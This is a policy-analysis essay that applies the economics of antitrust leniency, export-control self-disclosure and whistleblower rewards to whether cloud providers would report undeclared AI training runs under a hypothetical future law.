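If r is the chance that someone exposes the cartel, the member's expected result from staying silent, in millions of dollars, is 30(1 − r) − 160r. Confessing first costs it $20 million. The two are equal when r is 50 ÷ 190, or about 26%, so the member should confess if it thinks exposure is more likely than that. Without a leniency programme, confessing would cost the full $160 million, and silence would always be better.

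A member that stays silent might still be exposed, either because the authority finds the cartel unaided or because another member confesses. The table shows how likely each of the other members must be to confess before silence becomes the worse choice, assuming they decide independently.

| Chance that the authority finds the cartel unaided | With one other member | With four other members |
|---|---|---|
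| 5% | 22% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% | 2% |

Each member knows that the others are making the same comparison, so a small rise in suspicion can start a race to confess. When the authority's own chance of finding the cartel doubles from 10% to 20%, much less distrust is enough to break the conspiracy. The American government made this argument to the OECD, noting that cartel members can build trust among themselves but can't control suppliers, customers, employees or the employees' families. Powers listed fear of detection as one of three conditions for successful leniency, along with severe penalties and predictable rules.

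Spagnolo had worked out the theory more fully in *Divide et Impera* (2004). In ordinary cartel theory, a member that secretly undercuts the agreed price gains customers until the others notice and retaliate. With leniency, it can undercut them and report them at the same time, so it also escapes the fine. This makes betrayal more attractive and joining the cartel riskier. Spagnolo showed that an authority could in principle deter cartels completely by paying the first informant out of the others' fines.

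### How leniency can help a conspiracy

Massimo Motta and Michele Polo warned in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003) that leniency can encourage cartels by lowering the penalty their members expect. Suppose a cartel has two members, each facing a $100 million fine, and both rush to confess once an investigation opens. Each has an even chance of being first and avoiding the fine, so its expected fine is $50 million. If the authority would have convicted 80% of the cartels it investigated without a confession, leniency lowers the expected fine from $80 million to $50 million and makes collusion cheaper. Leniency has the opposite effect if the authority would have convicted only 30%, because the expected fine rises from $30 million to $50 million.

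Their main result was that leniency can still be the best policy for an authority with limited resources, and that it should then extend to firms that confess after an investigation has begun. The American Type B rule fits this fairly well, because it stays available until the Division has enough evidence to convict.

A successful programme can also weaken itself over time. The economists Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang found that leniency reduces the number of cartels if the authority keeps up its other investigations. Lapenta explains that the number can rise if confessions take up so much staff time that the authority stops looking for cartels itself. Cartels that stay silent are then less likely to be caught.

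### Evidence from real cartels

Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined American cartel prosecutions over 20 years, before and after the reform of 1993. Discoveries of cartels jumped soon after the reform, as expected if leniency helps authorities find existing cartels. They later fell, as expected if leniency also deters new cartels and so leaves fewer to find. The jump remained after Miller allowed for the state of the economy, the Division's budget and the size of fines. Miller estimated from his model that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

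The first estimate is easier to believe than the second, because nobody can count the cartels that authorities miss. Suppose an authority used to find 20 cartels a year and now finds ten. The number of cartels might have fallen from 100 to 50 while the authority kept finding a fifth of them, or it might have stayed at 100 while the share found fell from a fifth to a tenth. Miller uses the timing of discoveries to try to tell these cases apart, but has to assume that the cartels in the court records resemble the rest. Cartels whose members confess are probably less stable than those that stay hidden. Lapenta cites studies from Europe and the United States which suggest that the share of cartels escaping detection is high and has changed little in decades, though these studies also rely on strong assumptions.

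The European evidence for deterrence is weaker. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) looked at 61 cartels that the European Commission punished between 1990 and 2003. Investigations were about a year and a half shorter under the 1996 programme, but Brenner found no clear sign that cartels had become less stable. The programme gave the Commission much discretion over who received immunity, so applicants couldn't be sure of their reward until the Commission revised the rules in 2002.

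Authorities came to depend on confessions. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations began with an immunity applicant. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications, and another eight were based on evidence inspectors found while following up such applications.

### Experiments

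In a laboratory, researchers can count every cartel, including those that nobody reports. In *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008), Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent had volunteers play sellers in groups of three for at least 20 rounds. The sellers could agree to discuss prices. In some groups, a cartel had a 15% chance of being detected and fined in each round. In others, its members could also report it in return for a lower fine. With leniency, fewer cartels formed, they broke up sooner, and their members undercut one another more.

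Maria Bigoni and colleagues got more mixed results with two-member cartels in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012). Leniency again reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining ones were more stable, apparently because members expected prices to fall after a betrayal. Prices after a conviction were indeed lower under leniency, and convicted cartels were less likely to form again. When the experimenters also paid informants a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

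In a later experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), the same group found that a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them on its own, evidently because players feared their partners would report them. This is encouraging for a rule against secret training, which outsiders may find hard to detect. But the players were usually students risking modest sums, and none had a company, a career or a long relationship with the other party to protect.

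Experiments also suggest that lawsuits by victims can discourage confession. Lapenta describes a 2021 experiment in which groups of three sellers made noticeably fewer leniency applications when victims could sue, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cartels also became more stable.

### The fall in applications

According to Lapenta, leniency applications fell by 65% across 51 jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, and by 58% in those that are OECD members. Covid-19 explains only part of this, because the yearly average had already fallen by 42% by 2019. Cartel decisions also fell, but by less.

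Lapenta considers several causes and thinks none is sufficient alone:

- Deterrence may have reduced the number of cartels.
- Authorities may have relied too much on confessions and investigated less themselves.
- Claims for damages have become more common, particularly in Europe.
- International companies have to apply in many countries at once, under different rules and at considerable cost.
- Criminal penalties may have made the remaining cartels more careful to prevent defections.

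Damages can't be the whole explanation. Applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages hadn't recently changed, and in some European countries the fall began before the new rules arrived. A weaker threat of punishment could plausibly explain the American fall. Courts there imposed $2.8 billion in criminal antitrust fines and penalties in 2017, but only $2 million in 2022 and $10.6 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But fewer confessions could also have caused the low fines, by leaving the Division with fewer cases to bring.

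Applications have partly recovered. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. The OECD's yearly growth rates, which exclude the United States, show applications rising 58% in 2023 and falling 20% in 2024. Compounding the rates from 2016 to 2024 puts applications in 2024 at about 63% of their 2015 level.

US and European authorities both report a rise in leniency applications. A Division official said that the 2023 total was its second highest in a decade, according to JD Supra's *ABA International Cartel Workshop*, but gave no figures. Vasant and Hirst (2024), in *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications*, reported a fourth yearly rise at the Commission. Even so, the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) found that leniency applicants started only 11% of enforcement actions in 2025, while complaints started 32%, authorities started 25% on their own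 initiative, and the origin of another 29% was unknown. The total seems to include abuses of dominance, to which leniency doesn't apply, so the share for cartels alone would be higher.

A programme for undeclared training would also have to work sooner than many antitrust programmes have. In the OECD's data, applications tend to start low and peak between 12 and 24 years after a programme begins, although Miller found that cartel discoveries in the United States rose almost at once. Companies need time to learn the rules and to see that the authority keeps its promises. Governments could shorten the delay by choosing an agency that companies already know and fear to run the programme.

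### Paying employees to report

In July 2025 the Antitrust Division, with the US Postal Service, began to offer rewards to individual informants. An informant can receive 15% to 30% of the criminal fine, according to Jones Day's *Special Delivery* (2026). Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* explains that the information must be original and lead to penalties of at least $1 million, and that people who took part in the crime can qualify unless they led it or coerced others.

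The first reward came in January 2026. Steptoe's *One Million Reasons to Report an Antitrust Crime* reports that an informant received $1 million after EBLOCK, a vehicle auction company, agreed to a $3.28 million fine. This shows that the Division will pay, but one award isn't enough to show that rewards bring in cases the Division would otherwise have missed.

In a 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, the official in charge of American criminal antitrust enforcement, Glad, described the rewards as a second race, between a company and its own staff. If an employee reports first, the company can no longer get Type A leniency, because the Division already knows about the crime. The company may still qualify for Type B, but only until the employee's evidence is strong enough to convict it. Glad warned that companies could lose leniency while their lawyers were arranging the next meeting.

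He expected rewards to work particularly well when companies collude through software, because engineers, data scientists and account managers may all see what the software does. Many of a cloud provider's employees can also observe a large training run. But the current programme requires a link to the Postal Service, so it would not reward an engineer who reported secret training. If a new law copied its percentages, an informant would receive $75 million to $150 million from a $500 million fine.

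### A supplier and its customer

American antitrust leniency doesn't cover most arrangements between a supplier and its customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* is for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, which are agreements between competitors. In a hub-and-spoke case, competitors coordinate through a common supplier, customer or software firm, but Glad explained that criminal liability depends on an agreement among the competitors themselves, called the "rim". A deal between one cloud firm and one developer involves no such agreement. Unless Congress created a special programme, a provider reporting a criminal deal of this kind would probably rely on the Justice Department's general policy on self-disclosure, which since March 2026 has covered all corporate crimes except antitrust.

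A conspirator also has less reason to fear a confession when there is only one other party. In the earlier example, where the authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel, a member of a five-firm cartel should confess if it thinks each of the others is more than 5% likely to do so. With two firms, that threshold rises to 18%. Two firms can also watch each other more easily than five can.

The American rule that denies leniency to a scheme's originator could remove the race to confess. A developer that planned a secret run and then found a provider to host it would be the originator. Knowing this, the provider would have little reason to fear that its customer would confess first. Only the risk of exposure by others would remain, and in the example that risk would have to exceed 26% before confessing became the provider's better option.

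The parties' gains also differ, since a supplier may earn an ordinary profit while the customer expects something worth far more. This makes the supplier more likely than the customer to confess, but it also means the customer can afford to pay for silence. If the customer promises the supplier another $50 million when the project succeeds, the supplier should confess only once the chance of exposure reaches 42%, rather than 26%. Rivals in a cartel would have trouble explaining such a payment, but a supplier and its customer can include it in the price or call it a completion bonus.

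A court wouldn't enforce a secret promise of this kind, but a leniency programme might do so by accident. In *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (2006), Paolo Buccirossi and Spagnolo studied this problem using examples such as bribery. Suppose a businessman pays an official for a permit. The official can keep the money and do nothing, because the businessman would go to prison for complaining. If people who report themselves get much lighter sentences, the businessman can credibly threaten to report an official who cheats. The official then delivers the permit, and the two go through with a deal that neither would have risked without leniency.

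The danger is greatest in one-off deals between strangers. A provider that rents out chips by the month can already protect itself by switching them off if the customer stops paying, so leniency gives it less extra protection. Leniency matters more when the provider is owed a bonus after the training run, because it can no longer cut off the customer's chips to force payment.

Evidence on leniency for bribery comes mainly from experiments. In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested a proposal to give immunity to people who pay bribes for services they are entitled to, while still punishing the officials who demand them. Immunity reduced corrupt demands, but it worked less well when officials could retaliate or the person paying had little to gain by reporting. A cloud provider that depends on one customer for much of its income is open to similar retaliation.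 But the bribe payers in these experiments were victims paying under pressure, whereas a cloud provider that knowingly took part would be earning money from the crime.

Two British hub-and-spoke cases show that firms sometimes report their trading partners. In 2003 the Office of Fair Trading found that the toy maker Hasbro had fixed prices with the retailers Argos and Littlewoods. Hasbro supplied evidence against both customers and avoided a fine of £15.6 million. The office fined Argos £17.3 million and Littlewoods £5.4 million, though appeals later reduced both fines. In a later case about tobacco prices, the supermarket chain Sainsbury's received immunity for reporting arrangements between manufacturers and retailers. The office imposed fines of £225 million in 2010, but its case failed on appeal the following year.

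Both cases involved several retailers, so each participant had to worry about more than one possible informant. Hasbro was also under investigation over its dealings with distributors. The cases are therefore better evidence that a supplier will inform on valuable customers under pressure than that it will come forward unprompted.

A law on secret training could restore some of the pressure to confess first by letting the developer apply for leniency too, as European rules allow for a ringleader that coerced nobody. The provider could then no longer count on the developer to stay silent. The drawback is that a developer that planned the whole run might escape punishment by confessing just before the provider does.

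## Would a large cloud firm confess first?

Suppose a future law makes it an offence to host an undeclared run knowingly, and a cloud firm is already doing so. The firm can report the run and lose the contract, or keep quiet and hope that nobody else reports it. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- B, the profit the contract will still bring if the run stays secret
- F, the penalty if someone exposes the run
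- L, the cost that remains after a confession, such as a reduced fine, legal fees and lost customers
- r, the chance that someone exposes the run

Silence earns B with probability 1 − r and costs F with probability r, so on average it is worth B(1 − r) − Fr. Confession costs L for certain. The firm does better to confess when:

r > (L + B) ÷ (F + B)

A cloud firm deciding whether to confess makes the same comparison as a cartel member. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the provider keeps 30% of that as profit, B is $42 million at the start of the contract. Suppose F is $280 million, twice the contract price, and L is $20 million. The threshold is then 62 ÷ 322, or about 19%.

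The run can come to light because outsiders detect it or because another participant talks. These participants include the developer's staff, the provider's own engineers and anyone at a reseller who knows. If outsiders alone would detect the run 5% of the time, and p is the chance that a participant talks, then the chance that the run comes to light is r = 1 − 0.95(1 − p). This reaches 19% when p is about 15%.

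### Varying the numbers

The 30% margin, the $20 million and the 5% are invented. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of exposure needed | Chance that a participant talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 15% |
| Half the profit already earned (B = $21 million) | 14% | 9% |
| All the profit already earned (B = 0) | 7% | 2% |
| Developer promises a $50 million bonus (B = $92 million) | 30% | 26% |
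| Confession costs nothing (L = 0) | 13% | 8% |
| Confession costs $70 million | 35% | 31% |
| Confession costs $140 million | 57% | 54% |
| Exposure costs $1.28 billion | 5% | 0% |

The threshold for confessing falls as the contract runs, because the provider has less profit left to lose. The provider is therefore most willing to confess when the training is nearly finished and a report can do least to stop it. An authority could counter this by offering better terms for confessing in the first weeks of a run than in the last.

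A provider that thought exposure more than 13% likely (42 ÷ 322) would expect to lose money on the contract and should never have taken it. One that did take it presumably thought the risk was lower, and so well below the 19% at which it would confess. For it to confess, something besides leniency has to raise its estimate of the risk, such as an engineer resigning angrily, an inspector's letter or the exposure of a similar run elsewhere.

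A nervous provider can also end the contract quietly. It gives up the remaining profit and avoids L, but still risks F if the run is discovered later. Leaving costs less than confessing if the remaining chance of discovery is below L ÷ F, which is 7% in the example. Authorities can discourage this by requiring providers to keep records of chip-hours for years, so investigators can find old runs.

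### What export law offers today

No law yet sets a penalty for hosting an undeclared run. American export law is the nearest guide, since it now covers some rentals of AI chips to Chinese-owned customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* puts the maximum civil penalty for a violation at the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024). For leased equipment, the value is generally that of the lease. If officials valued a cloud contract the same way, the maximum for a $140 million rental would be the $280 million in the example.

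The starting point for a settlement depends on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether officials consider it "egregious". For a $140 million rental, the limits would be:

| | Firm disclosed it | Officials learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $70 million | $140 million |
| Egregious | $140 million | $280 million |

Officials would probably call a knowingly hosted run egregious, because they give most weight to wilfulness, awareness and harm to the aims of the controls. In an egregious case, disclosure halves the maximum penalty. If a firm expects to pay the maximum that applies whether or not it discloses, L is half of F, and the threshold can't fall below 50% however small B is. In the example it is 57%. A residual cost of $20 million therefore assumes much better terms than export law guarantees.

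Officials can reduce this amount further for exceptional cooperation, which includes substantial help in investigating someone else. A provider that handed over good evidence against the developer might therefore pay far less than $140 million, but it would have to confess before it knew the size of the reduction.

The procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. For a serious violation, a firm:

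1. sends the bureau's enforcement office a brief notice as soon as possible after discovering the violation;
2. reviews all the exports it has doubts about;
3. sends a full account within 180 days, unless the office grants more time.

If the firm meets the deadline, the office dates the disclosure from the first notice, which is similar to a marker in antitrust. Senior management must have authorised the disclosure, and the office must receive it before any American agency has learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. The provider therefore risks being too late if the developer or one of its own staff reports first.

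The first firm to disclose doesn't get immunity. The office alone decides how much weight to give a disclosure, and it can still refer the case to the Justice Department. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department's Criminal Division, under its own policy, presumes it won't prosecute a firm that discloses in time, cooperates and puts things right.

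Staying silent also carries legal risks. Under the penalty guidelines, a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation counts against a firm. A firm that has told the bureau who will use its chips must also correct that statement as soon as it learns otherwise. This duty could matter more after the November 2026 rule, under which American-owned companies must file monthly reports to keep their exemption from one of its licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

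Disclosures rose after the bureau began improving its terms in 2022. According to WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*, significant disclosures rose by nearly 30% in the year after the changes, and industry tips that gave investigators usable leads rose by nearly 20%. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports an 80% rise in disclosures of serious violations in fiscal year 2023, and a 33% rise in reports by companies about others. These figures are modest evidence that better terms bring more confessions, because they come from the bureau itself and because it greatly expanded its controls on Russia and on chips for China in the same period, which gave companies more rules they could violate.

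The bureau has also fined companies that came forward. The law firm Troutman cites Exyte, which paid a penalty despite disclosing its own violations, and warns that companies may deal with problems internally if such penalties become more common.

### How large firms have behaved

Amazon and Microsoft have both reported themselves for breaking American sanctions. Amazon's breaches were mostly small retail orders. OFAC (2020), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, found that over seven years Amazon sold about $269,000 of goods and services to people on sanctions lists or in places such as Crimea, Iran and Syria. Its screening software had failed to recognise an address in "Yalta, Krimea", for example. The maximum penalty was $1.04 billion, and Amazon paid $134,523.

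Microsoft's case more closely resembles that of a cloud firm with a dishonest branch. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft sold $12.1 million of software and related services to sanctioned customers, most of them in Russia or Crimea and many through resellers. It found the sales in a review it had started itself, had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the correspondence, and disclosed what they found. OFAC settled for $2.98 million, though the maximum penalty was $404.6 million (OFAC, 2023). A parallel export case brought the total to $3.3 million, according to the Treasury Department's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023).

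Some of the Russian sales were deliberate. When Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned company, Microsoft Russia employees arranged its orders under a pseudonym. But OFAC had no evidence that Microsoft's American offices or management knew. Headquarters was reporting employees who had deceived it, and it could discipline or dismiss them while admitting to little more than poor controls. A hyperscaler that discovered a regional office hosting a secret training run would be in a similar position and would probably disclose it too.

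These precedents are much weaker evidence of what a firm would do if its senior managers had made the deal. Both companies paid under 1% of the maximum penalty for what were mainly lapses, and neither had a large contract to lose by coming forward.

In another sanctions case, OFAC imposed a harsher penalty, settling for $275 million over $192 million of payments for gas that came from Iran. It judged the case egregious, and the buyer had not disclosed it. At that rate, F on a $140 million contract would be about $200 million, while L at Microsoft's rate would be about $34 million. The provider should then confess if it thinks the chance of exposure is more than about 31%. However, a provider that knowingly took part would probably pay a higher rate than Microsoft did.

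TD Bank did not come forward. From January 2018 to April 2024 it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring, although regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns. It told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. Five employees helped one network launder about $39 million. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It received only a 20% penalty reduction, for partial cooperation and reforms.

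In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, Argentieri praised the bank's cooperation but said it began when the bank learned of the investigation. Compliance staff had joked that the bank was an "easy target" for criminals. The bank's main offence was neglect, and most of its managers had no agreement with any launderer. The case still shows that many people inside a large company can know about serious wrongdoing for years without the company reporting it.

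The closest recent case to a deliberate conspiracy involves servers rather than rented computing. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against three people for allegedly diverting AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that they used false documents, a pass-through company and dummy servers to fool inspectors. One of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

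The FBI credits its own investigation for the case. A consultant to Supermicro pleaded guilty only after the March indictment, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that the company dismissed several employees and maintains that senior management didn't know. If prosecutors are right, a scheme worth billions of dollars continued until investigators found it, even though several people knew about it.

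### What a large provider has at stake

A large firm risks much more than one contract. The bureau can deny a violator export privileges, which would cut off American chips for its data centres abroad. The Defense Department and other agencies can suspend the firm from government contracts. Suppose exposure brings a 10% chance of losing $10 billion of other business. That adds an expected $1 billion to F, which lowers the threshold to 5%.

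But a confession can bring the same sanctions. If confessing carries even a 2% chance of that $10 billion loss, L rises to $220 million and the threshold goes back up to 20%. The firm's other business therefore gives it a reason to confess only if the authority can promise to exempt firms that confess from these sanctions. The firm's managers will also know that officials may hesitate to cut off a hyperscaler that runs much of the government's own computing.

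Large firms also have more people who might talk. If 33 employees know about the run and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will, which is enough to change the result in the original example. But colleagues don't act independently, because they have the same managers and similar stock options and confidentiality agreements. TD Bank's experience suggests that a company can't assume one of them will speak.

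The provider may lose customers whether or not it confesses. AI labs rent machines from firms they trust with unpublished models, and some may avoid a provider that has reported a client. Others would be more alarmed to learn that their provider had helped a client break the law. The developer could also sue for breach of contract or confidentiality. Its case would be weak if the run was clearly illegal, but strong if the provider had misread a lawful job.

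Under current export terms, a hyperscaler whose senior managers had agreed to a secret run would probably stay silent until it saw an investigation coming. It would be more likely to confess if an agency could tell it in advance that it would keep its chip supply and government contracts. A change of management would also make confession more likely, since the new managers could blame the old ones.

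### Owners, small firms and governments

Some cloud firms own shares in the developers they serve. Suppose a provider owns 20% of a developer, and a secret model would add $10 billion to the developer's value. The provider's share of that gain adds $2 billion to its B, so it should confess only if exposure is at least about 89% likely. Bringing the threshold back to 19% would require a penalty of about $8.7 billion. A fine based on the contract price is far too small for such a provider, so the law would need to base it on the whole group's worldwide revenue or the model's value.

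A company that trains in its own data centres can still report itself, but it would be giving up the model it was hiding. Outsiders such as a landlord, an electricity supplier or a chip maker usually know too little to inform on the company as a cloud provider could, so that role falls to its employees and to inspectors.

A small neocloud that depends on one customer has less reason to confess. Suppose it is worth $60 million apart from the contract. A $280 million fine can't cost its owners more than that $60 million, so the threshold rises from 19% to 61%. If losing the customer would bankrupt the firm, confessing never pays, because the owners lose everything whether it confesses or is caught. An authority could change this by paying the firm out of the developer's fine. A payment of $62 million would cover the lost profit and the cost of confessing, but it might also tempt firms to take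 secret contracts just to report them.

Prison is a better threat to the managers of a small firm, since bankruptcy doesn't protect them from it. But the firm can't make a valid disclosure without senior management, and in a small firm the senior manager may be the main suspect. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). If such charges are true, the only people at the company likely to come forward are the owner's employees.

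A provider acting on its government's orders has almost nothing to fear from the authorities at home, and might face treason charges for confessing abroad. No reduction in fines would outweigh that risk. Other governments have some influence over the firm if it needs American chips or runs data centres in third countries. Otherwise they would have to rely on intelligence agencies and on individual defectors, who would want somewhere safe to live and protection for their families.

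### Duties to report suspicion

Lawmakers could stop relying on confessions and require providers to report anything suspicious, as banks must. This requirement would also cover providers whose customers have deceived them. The main danger is that providers would report too much.

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this problem for money laundering. A bank sees a customer's transactions and decides which to report, the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate, and the bank pays a fine if it fails to report a real case. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it finds less suspicious. The government then has more trouble telling which reports matter, so the reports can become less informative overall even as their number grows.

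The same reasoning applies to a cloud firm. Let q be the chance that a job is an undeclared run, d the chance that the authorities would catch the provider if it failed to report one, and c the cost of making a report. The provider reports when q × d × fine is greater than c. Suppose that a report costs $100,000 in staff time and annoyed customers, and that d is 20%:

| Fine for a missed run | The provider reports if the chance of a violation is above |
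|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 20 |
| $280 million | 1 in 560 |
| $2.8 billion | 1 in 5,600 |

In the earlier example with five covert runs among 10,000 large jobs, a good classifier flagged 205 jobs, and about one in 43 of those was a real violation. With a fine of $10 million, the provider would investigate a flagged job further before reporting it. With a fine of $280 million, it would report all 205 without further investigation. With a fine of $2.8 billion, it would report all 10,000 jobs without using the classifier, because one in 2,000 is a violation and reporting every job would be safest. The authority would then learn no more from the reports than from a customer list.

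Takáts (2006), in an earlier version of the paper, found the banking evidence consistent with the model. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues likewise call excessive, useless reporting a crucial shortcoming that anti-money-laundering rules must be designed to address.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) measured how reporting changed at Italian banks after the authorities inspected them. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities took some follow-up action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that regulators can use inspections to get more reports without overwhelming themselves with bad ones, though it doesn't refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines.

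Cloud regulators have an easier task than banking regulators in one respect, because they can base much of the reporting on numbers. A provider could automatically report every customer above a set amount of chip-hours, and an official could check those customers against the register. The provider would need judgement only for cases that can't be identified from numbers, such as a customer whose traffic doesn't match what it says it is doing. For those cases, a moderate fine and occasional inspections would work better than a ruinous fine. A small fee for each report would also discourage providers from reporting every doubt.

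A duty to report doesn't replace leniency. A provider that has joined a secret run has already broken the law, and it breaks the law again if it doesn't report the run. Punishing the second offence too gives the provider another reason to keep quiet, unless leniency covers both.

### Protection from suits and from other countries

Lawmakers can reduce L without paying anyone. If the provider expects to lose $50 million to a suit by its customer, L is $70 million and the threshold is 35%. A law that blocked such suits would bring the threshold back to 19%. American banks already have this kind of protection when they report suspicious transactions. A law for cloud firms should cover reports made in good faith that turn out to be wrong, because those are the reports a customer could successfully sue over. It should also override the privacy statute that restricts what providers may voluntarily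 tell the government.

Penalties from other countries are harder to deal with. A large provider may be based in one country, with its data centre in another and its customer in a third. Supermicro's troubles show how these cases spread across borders. In July 2026 the company insisted that it was cooperating with an investigation in Taiwan and was not a target (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro*). By mid-November Singapore was disputing its claims of cooperation there, and Supermicro's shares had fallen 23% (Scott, 2026, *Singapore Disputes Super Micro's Cooperation Claims*).

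Suppose two other countries would each fine the provider $50 million, whether or not it confessed in the United States. L becomes $120 million and F becomes $380 million, so the threshold is 38%. If both countries agreed to honour an American grant of immunity, L would fall back to $20 million and the threshold to 15%. That is lower than in the original example because exposure would cost the provider more.

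This kind of promise is hard to make even within one government. Attridge points out in *The Department's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policy Changes* that antitrust leniency does not bind other parts of the Justice Department, which could in theory prosecute an applicant for other offences. There was modest coordination in Microsoft's settlement, where the bureau took $276,382 off the penalty because Microsoft was also settling with OFAC.

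A treaty on AI training could go further by letting a provider reserve its place once, at the treaty's technical body, and binding every member to accept the result. The members would need to agree on the terms beforehand, because a provider won't confess while governments negotiate over its case. They would also have to decide what happens if a member doubts that the provider told the whole truth. A joint panel could settle such disputes, but a state might not trust the panel if it suspected that its own companies had been victims or beneficiaries. Countries outside the treaty could still impose their own penalties.

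### Rewards for employees

Employee rewards affect r instead of L, and don't need management's consent. American agencies already have several such programmes. Pillsbury's survey includes a Treasury programme for money laundering and sanctions cases that pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. On a $280 million penalty, the reward would be $28 million to $84 million. Between 2011 and 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. In 2023 it paid one informant $279 million.

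Informants do respond to these offers. A programme that the Justice Department's Criminal Division launched in August 2024 attracted more than 250 tips in its first few months, many about conduct the government hadn't known of. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy EY, more than half of employees doubted that their company would deal with misconduct they reported internally, and nearly half feared retaliation. Managers who had agreed to a secret run would not deal with an internal report about it.

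Under the export rules, an employee's tip can also take away the company's chance to disclose. The Criminal Division has a better rule. A firm keeps its presumption against prosecution if it reports within 120 days of an internal complaint, even if the employee has already gone to the government. A similar rule for cloud firms would give honest managers time to check an engineer's claim while limiting how long they could wait to report it.

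Rewards may do more to stop providers from joining a secret run than to make them confess. If a reward raises the chance that a participant talks from 5% to 20%, the total chance of exposure rises from about 10% to 24%. The provider would then expect to lose about $35 million by taking the contract, instead of gaining about $11 million. A developer would have to offer much more money, look for a provider with less to lose, or try to hide the run from the provider.
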